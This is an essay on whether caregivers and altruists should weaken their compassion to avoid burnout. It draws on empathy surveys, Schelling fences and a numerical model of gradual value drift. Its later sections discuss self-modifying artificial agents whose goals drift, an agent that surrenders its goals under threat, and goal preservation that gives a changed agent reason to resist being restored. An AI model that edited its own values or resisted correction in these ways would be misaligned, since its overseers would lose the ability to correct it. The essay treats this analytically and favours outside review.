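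The largest survey is *Empathy in Clinical Practice* (Gleichgerrcht and Decety, 2013), in which 7,584 physicians from more than 20 countries answered questionnaires in Spanish. They measured personal distress (unease at other people's emotions) separately from empathic concern. A subset of 1,881 answered all the questions, including some about helping others and recognising their own feelings. *Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome*, a meta-analysis, combined eight studies of nurses' empathic concern and six of their personal distress. Two smaller surveys help show how much the answer varies. *To be or not to be empathic* (Lamothe, Boujut and colleagues, 2014) covers 294 French general practitioners, and *Experiences of burnout, anxiety, and empathy among health profession students* covers students at Qatar University during the COVID-19 pandemic.

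| Source | Who took part | People with more distress had | People with more concern had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleichgerrcht and Decety | Physicians | More burnout (0.14) | More burnout (0.11) |
| *Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome* | Nurses | More burnout (0.30) | No clear difference (−0.10) |
| Lamothe and colleagues | General practitioners | Not measured | Less burnout (−0.17) |
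| *Experiences of burnout, anxiety, and empathy among health profession students* | Students | More exhaustion and cynicism | More exhaustion |

The figures for nurses are correlations, while those for physicians and general practitioners are adjusted for some other traits, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But distress was associated with more burnout wherever researchers measured it, while concern was sometimes associated with more burnout and sometimes with less.

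Part of the disagreement about concern may come from how researchers define burnout. If a questionnaire counts coldness towards patients as burnout, a doctor who has stopped caring will get a higher score for that reason alone. Low concern and burnout will then go together even if neither causes the other. Gleichgerrcht and Decety used a scale that defines burnout as hopelessness and difficulty in doing one's job, and physicians with more concern had slightly more burnout on that scale. The students in Qatar with more concern were also more exhausted, but not clearly more or less cynical. These results somewhat support the idea that caring is tiring.

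Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A nurse may burn out because she cares too little to find the work rewarding, or she may care less because she has burned out. *A scoping review on the relationship between mental wellbeing and medical professionalism* favours the second explanation and treats a decline in empathy as a result of burnout. If that is right, a nurse who notices that she no longer minds how her patients are doing should take it as a warning rather than a sign that she has found a way to keep working. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to measure concern in new nurses and see who was still working years later. Surveys of working doctors also miss those who have quit, so if the most caring ones leave first, the surveys will make caring look safer than it is.

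The same doubt applies to distress, since exhausted people may become easier to upset. Klimecki and colleagues' experiment reduces this doubt a little, because training in sharing others' pain made people feel worse within a week. This is evidence that sharing pain causes bad feelings, but not that those feelings lead to burnout.

The case for weakening concern is strongest if the figures for physicians reflect cause and effect. On that assumption, an average physician who lowered her concern by one standard deviation, to below that of about 84% of her colleagues, would lower her burnout by 0.11 standard deviations, only from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile. Her satisfaction from helping patients would also fall, by 0.12 standard deviations. If she instead lowered her distress by one standard deviation, her burnout would fall by 0.14 and her satisfaction would rise by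 0.22. Her secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, would fall by 0.35, compared with 0.13 if she lowered her concern. So even on this assumption, lowering her distress would help her more on all three measures, and she would still care about her patients.

Some detached doctors seem to avoid exhaustion. Gleichgerrcht and Decety found 100 physicians who reported little satisfaction from helping patients but also little burnout or secondary trauma. They took an average of 4.9 sick days a year, compared with 11.7 for physicians who reported high strain and little satisfaction. But another 522 physicians reported high satisfaction and little strain, and they took only 5.4 sick days. They also had more concern for others than the detached group. Doctors can therefore avoid exhaustion without being detached, and those who did were about five times as common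 in this study as the detached group.

### What committed altruists do about guilt

Donors who try to do the most good possible face a similar problem, though they don't meet the people they help. However much they give, somebody still needs the next dollar more than they do.

In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), the philosopher Peter Singer describes Julia Wise, a social worker who became a prominent effective altruist. When she shopped, she would ask herself whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman elsewhere needed to get her child vaccinated. This became maddening, so she and her husband decided in advance how much they would give away and treated the rest as theirs to spend.

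Wise still thought about children like the woman's when she set the amount to give, but she no longer had to weigh them against every purchase. She could do this without deciding that the woman's child mattered less. Setting an amount limited her effort and also removed most of the occasions for guilt.

In a later essay, *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019), Wise says that improving the world is one of her goals, but that she has others, such as being a good spouse and enjoying time with her children. She does not try to justify everything she does by how much good it does for the world. Altruists who let themselves rest only because it will help them do more good have to keep checking whether each holiday is helping, which makes it harder to rest. Wise's approach avoids this problem.

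Nate Soares, who has written about motivation for a similar audience, emphasizes feeling more. In *On Caring* (2014), he observes that he cannot feel a billion times as much for a billion people as he does for one. He concludes that his feelings are a poor measure of how much those people matter, so he relies on arithmetic to decide what to do. His series *Replacing Guilt* argues that guilt motivates people poorly in the long term. One of its essays, *Detach the Grim-o-meter*, advises readers not to let their mood depend on how bad the world is. In effect, Soares recommends keeping terminal concern as wide as possible while feeling only as much as a person can bear.

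These accounts show that people can set such limits and still be committed altruists, but they are weak evidence that the limits kept them going. People who tried the same methods and gave up anyway are less likely to write essays about it. Law and colleagues' survey suggests that generous donors do not need to be cold, but it measured their giving at one point in time, not how long they kept it up.

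### Changing hours and feelings before concern

Working conditions may exhaust people more than their temperament does. In Gleichgerrcht and Decety's analysis, empathy, altruism and difficulty in recognising emotions together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in burnout. Among physicians with high strain and little satisfaction, 55% worked on-call shifts, compared with 39% of those with high satisfaction and little strain. On-call doctors may differ from others in many ways, but it would still make sense for the hospice nurse to look at her rota before trying to change her feelings.

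Working fewer hours and caring less would both reduce a clinician's effort, but they would cut different activities. Suppose she gives her patients' good a weight of 1, the same as her own. With an extra shift, she loses 4 units of well-being and does her patients 6 units of good, so she takes it. During her normal hours, she also phones patients' families. She loses 1 unit with each call and does 1.5 units of good. If she lowered the weight to 0.5, she would value the good done by the extra shift at only 3, less than the 4 she loses, and refuse it. That might save her from exhaustion. But she would value the good done by each call at only 0.75, so she would stop calling too, even if the calls had never tired her much. A rule against extra shifts would let her rest and still make the calls.

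She may find the rule hard to follow because she cares so much. If a patient is frightened at the end of her shift, she will want to stay. But her manager can send her home, and a colleague can sit with the patient, so she does not have to care less in order to leave.

Even with shorter hours, she would still grieve over every patient she looked after. If she tends to imagine each death as her own, she has reason to try compassion training. It takes a couple of weeks, and she can stop if her patients seem worse off. The evidence that it would keep her in the job is weak, but she would give up only a kind of suffering that does her patients little good.

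If neither change is enough, she could train new nurses or move to a ward where fewer patients die. She would spend less time with dying patients, but she would still want them to be comfortable, and she could come back when she had recovered. Caring less in order to keep going would make sense only if none of this worked and she couldn't do the job any other way, and by then she might do better to let somebody else do it.

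## Whether weakened care stays where it was set

Suppose the hospice nurse has tried everything else and makes herself care a little less about her patients so that she can stay in her job. If the next winter is harder, she may think about doing it again. She will already care less when she decides, so she may accept a loss to her patients that she would have refused a year earlier. Each step can look reasonable to her when she takes it, even if she would never have agreed at the start to go so far.

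### A series of small pills

Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill people. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone instead offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and the money might save lives if he gave it to charity. The same person then repeats the offer.

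Gandhi might decide beforehand that he can safely take five pills and no more. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of Gandhi's reluctance to murder. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but he thinks it would be fine to drop to 90%. If each new Gandhi is comfortable with losing another 5%, the last one will be a murderer. Yet it also seems odd for Gandhi to refuse the first pill, because he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid becoming someone who behaves almost exactly as he does.

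Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a dividing line that is arbitrary but stands out enough for people to hold to it. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop after five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could leave the things he valued most with a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. The 95% Gandhi would prefer a fence at 90%, so the original Gandhi has to set the fence before he takes the first pill.

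Alexander gives an everyday example. He starts a computer game in the evening and means to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and at 12:10 they seem harmless again, because he always overvalues the next ten minutes. He can make himself stop by treating midnight as the only limit he could keep, so that the alternative to stopping is probably playing all night. A donor who gives away 10% of her income has a similar limit. If she drops to 9%, she will find it harder to explain to herself what would be wrong with 8%.

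### Ten cuts

A series of acceptable changes can take an agent's care weight from 1 to 0. For example, the agent might receive 10 units for itself each time it lowers the weight by 0.1, but each cut also makes it treat other people worse. The first cut leaves them 9.5 units worse off, the second a further 10.5, and so on up to 18.5 for the tenth.

| Cut | Weight of the agent that decides | Harm to others | Harm as that agent counts it | Net value at the original weight |
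|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10.5 | 9.45 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11.5 | 9.2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 8.75 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 7.25 | −4.5 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 6.2 | −5.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 16.5 | 4.95 | −6.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 3.5 | −7.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 1.85 | −8.5 |

The agent accepts every cut because it always counts the harm as less than the 10 units it receives. By the end it has gained 100 units, other people have lost 140, and it no longer cares about them at all. By the weight it originally gave others, only the first cut was worth making. The harm nearly doubles over the series of offers, but the agent's estimate of it falls by four fifths, so the more harmful offers look better to it.

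The agent would not slide like this if the rewards went to other people. With a weight of 0.9 after the first cut, it would value 10 units for others at 9 and the harm from the second cut at 9.45, so it would refuse the second cut. Gandhi slides because the pills weaken his reluctance to kill without weakening his interest in a million dollars. An altruist is therefore in more danger of sliding when the reward for caring less goes to itself, or to people it still cares about as much as before.

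It would also stop if it could take the money without changing what it cares about. An agent that did 9.5 units of harm for a payment of 10 units and kept its weight at 1 would refuse to do 10.5 units of harm for the same payment. This is a strong argument for changing rules and habits instead of concern. A man who adopts a bad rule about his brother's debts can still see how much the rule hurts his brother.

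Looking ahead can stop the slide, but only if the agent's care hasn't already fallen too far. Suppose that each agent can foresee what its successors will do and that the offers end as soon as one of them refuses. An agent whose care has fallen to 0.6 foresees that it will go all the way. It expects to gain 60 more units and counts the remaining harm to others as 0.6 × 96 = 57.6, so it carries on. An agent at 0.7 counts the remaining harm as 75.95, which is more than its gain of 70, so it refuses. The agents at 0.9 and 0.8 know that the slide will end at 0.7, so both accept. The original agent foresees that accepting the first cut would lead to three, which would bring it 30 units and harm others by 31.5, so it refuses.

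By refusing to weaken its care, the altruist loses only the half unit that a single cut would have gained. But if it miscalculates and its care falls to 0.6, foresight will not prevent further cuts, because it will welcome the cuts it foresees.

A fence would let the original agent collect the half unit safely. The agent at 0.9 would gain at most 0.55 by going further, so the threat of losing a possession worth 1 unit would stop it. An agent at 0.5 would gain 8.75 from the remaining five cuts, so stopping it would take a much larger threat. A fence therefore needs the smallest threat at the beginning, when the agent has the least desire to cross it.

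### From paperclips to thumbtacks

The ten cuts all go in the same direction, but two changes that each seem sensible can turn a goal into its opposite. Miller and colleagues describe an artificial agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects the change to produce more of what it originally wanted.

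They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave the universe with 5 units of paperclips and 5 of thumbtacks, while surrender would leave it with no paperclips and 40 units of thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximiser puts half its weight on each, so it values war at 5 and surrender at 20, and it surrenders. It now detests the paperclips it was built to make, although it agreed to both changes and each was an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

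Something similar could happen to a doctor who wants to help two feuding clans. To win the trust of one, he lets himself become especially attached to it. A landowner later offers that clan a hospital if the doctor will help drive the other clan out. Because of his new attachment, he may think the hospital is worth it.

Miller and colleagues suggest a remedy that the agent has to build into its first change. When it starts to care about thumbtacks, it should also make itself unwilling to change again unless the change is an improvement by its original goal. It would then refuse to surrender, since war leaves 5 units of paperclips and surrender leaves none. If it adds a similar condition every time, each later change has to be an improvement by every set of values it has had. In the example of the ten cuts, the agent would stop after the first, because the second is a loss at a weight of 1.

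But the agent usually changed its values to win somebody's trust, and its partners may not want its old values to keep so much control. Miller and colleagues note that the agent might also restrict how many further limits its later self can add, so that the later self stays free to make any change that would serve the original goal. A thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust a partner that could stop caring about thumbtacks the next time its values change.

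How much trust the agent loses depends on whether its original values can only block further changes or can also undo the first one. Take the altruist who lowers its care weight for a friend from 1 to 0.2 to deter kidnappers. If its original values can only block further cuts, the kidnappers still expect it to refuse the ransom. If those values can also restore the old weight, the kidnappers expect the altruist to restore it once they have seized her, because paying 5 would then spare her 20 units of harm. Being able to restore the weight would be much better for the friend if she had already been kidnapped, but it makes the kidnapping more likely.

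Even a rule that only forbids changes can frustrate a partner. The thumbtack maximiser may later propose a change that would produce many more thumbtacks but lose a few paperclips, and the other agent will have to refuse.

### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of each change it makes to itself, judges them by its present goals and always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent falls slightly short of these conditions. It uses the same model, with a score between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ.

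An agent that can modify itself can do very badly if it does not always choose the best action. If its choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, after *t* steps of possible self-modification it may lose up to ε / γ^(*t* − 1) of the value it could still have achieved, with a maximum loss of 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at the 23rd and about 1 at the 45th. By the 67th step, it reaches the maximum of 10, which is all the value the agent could have achieved.

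The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. One unit of harm 44 steps from now counts as slightly less than 0.01 today, so an agent careless about differences of 0.01 may accept a self-edit that causes that harm. If the agent could not edit itself, it would choose again at that step, and its error would still be small. With heavier discounting, such as a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the agent may lose everything by the ninth step.

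Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that always choose the action they judge best but have slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. These agents' possible losses do not grow over time. With the same numbers, an agent with slightly wrong values loses at most 0.2, however long it runs, because it keeps acting on values that are almost right and does not want to make them worse.

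For an altruist, this suggests that carelessness about self-edits can be more dangerous than a small mistake about what is good for people. A nurse who slightly overestimates how much her patients enjoy conversation will keep making the same small mistake. But if she makes herself colder to make the next month easier, with little thought for the patients she will have in five years, she may end up much colder than she intended.

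But these are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any moment and that nobody can correct it. People change slowly, and they have coworkers who notice. So the result is a better reason to keep those coworkers involved than to expect every nurse who hardens a little to end up indifferent.

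### What suppressing compassion does to people

People suppress their compassion, for instance when they walk past a beggar, though they can't lower their care by an exact amount. In *The Cost of Callousness* (2012), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested whether suppressing compassion affects how much people care about morality.

The researchers showed participants 15 images of people such as crying babies, the homeless, and victims of war and famine. They told one group to try not to feel compassion and another to try not to feel distress. A third group let their emotions come freely. Afterwards, all participants reported how much being a moral person mattered to them and whether they thought people should always follow moral rules.

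According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Suppressing Feelings of Compassion Makes People Feel Less Moral*, people who suppressed compassion lost some of their commitment to morality. The summary of the paper behind the press release is more careful and describes a trade-off. Among people who had suppressed compassion, those who still cared a lot about being moral were more willing to say that moral rules could be broken, while those who still thought that people should always follow the rules cared less about being moral. People who had suppressed distress or had let themselves feel whatever they felt did not show this pattern.

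People can show a trade-off without becoming less moral on average. Suppose two people would normally score 5 on both questions. If suppressing compassion led one to score 7 and 3 and the other 3 and 7, there would be a trade-off, but the average on each question would still be 5. The experiment is therefore better evidence that suppressing compassion unsettles people's view of themselves than that it steadily reduces their concern for others.

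Cameron and Payne attribute the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct clashes with their beliefs. Someone who thinks a good person would feel for a starving child, and who has just tried not to, can decide either that the rules are flexible or that being good is not so important. If this is right, the reason for suppressing compassion should matter. The surgeon who stops reacting to cries so that she can clean a burn faster has nothing to excuse, but a man who ignores a beggar to save a dollar does.

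Cameron is less reassuring about medicine. He suggests that a professional culture in which people constantly suppress compassion may erode the standards that ensure good care, though he calls this speculative. He also points out that caring about being moral and believing in moral rules both predict conduct such as volunteering and not cheating. But he and Payne measured attitudes soon after a slideshow. They did not test how participants later treated others, or whether suppressing compassion once makes it easier to do again, as a gradual decline like Gandhi's would require.

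Later work has cast doubt on a related claim by Cameron and Payne, that people suppress compassion when it might require them to give something up. In their experiment with 120 people, published in 2011, participants who expected a request for money felt less compassion for eight children in Darfur than for one, while those who expected no request felt more for the eight. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 people in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022). Their participants felt more compassion for eight children whether or not they expected a request, and the difference Cameron and Payne had found between the two groups was absent.

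Hagman and colleagues' result makes it less certain how often people suppress compassion to save money without being told to. It does not contradict the 2012 experiment, because they did not test what happens after people suppress compassion. The 2012 result also fits the evidence on burnout, in that a nurse who reduces her distress seems to put her patients and her own view of morality at less risk than one who reduces her compassion.

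Broken giving pledges would be easy to misread as more direct evidence of a slide. Suppose 70 of every 100 donors who keep their pledge at 10% of income are still giving after five years, compared with 40 of every 100 who cut it to 5%. The cut may have started a slide, or the people who made it may already have been losing interest. Some may have lost their jobs but still care as much as ever. A charity could separate these explanations by suggesting a lower pledge to randomly chosen donors, then tracking how many keep giving and how many of those who stop for lack of money start again when they can afford it.

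### Keeping a change within limits

An altruist can try to keep a change from going further by setting a date on which it ends. The man who drives his neighbour to dialysis could tell the clinic that he will do two trips a week until Easter, and ask it to put him down for three again after that. If he then wants to keep doing only two, he has to tell the clinic.

But if he cares less about her by Easter, he may well ask for another three months, and then for three more. He could agree beforehand to extend the arrangement at most once. A date also works badly when the purpose is to influence someone who can wait. If the man stops paying his brother's debts until June, and his brother knows it, his brother can borrow from other people and bring him the bills in July. And a man who resumes his timetable on the agreed date may still not want to drive.

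Another safeguard is to let somebody else judge whether the change should continue, because that person's care won't have weakened along with the altruist's. In the example of the ten cuts, an outsider with a weight of 1 would turn down the second offer. The man's neighbour knows better than anyone whether she is missing appointments, but she depends on him and may be afraid to complain. Her doctor would be a safer choice, provided the doctor relies on the clinic's records and not on the man.

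Reviewers can change too. If the nurses on a ward have all become less caring, each will think the others are normal. The altruist may also replace a strict reviewer with a more agreeable one, so it should give up the power to replace reviewers before it changes its own care.

Alexander's friend may not go through with destroying Gandhi's possessions once Gandhi has taken the sixth pill, because doing so would help nobody and the friend is fond of him. Gandhi can foresee this, so he might do better to choose a stranger who is paid to carry out instructions. He should also be careful about what he hands over, because a loss to others deters an agent less once its care has weakened. If crossing the line would cost a charity 12 units, an agent with a weight of 1 counts the loss as 12, but one with a weight of 0.5 counts it as only 6. Losing 12 units of their own money would deter both agents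 equally.

The altruist can also choose a change that is easy to reverse. The nurse could move to another ward for six months instead of teaching herself that the dying do not matter much. But the changed agent also has to want to reverse it. An agent that has come to care less would do less of what it now wants if it cared more again, so goal preservation gives it the same kind of reason to stay as it is that Gandhi had to refuse the first pill.

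It is therefore safer if the change wears off by itself. A drug that dulls the nurse's concern for a week is less dangerous than one that dulls it until she takes an antidote, because she might never choose to take the antidote. Even so, she may like being calm and take another dose every week. A colleague who kept the supply could refuse to give her more. The nurse should authorise that refusal before the first dose, because she may resent it when she asks for more.
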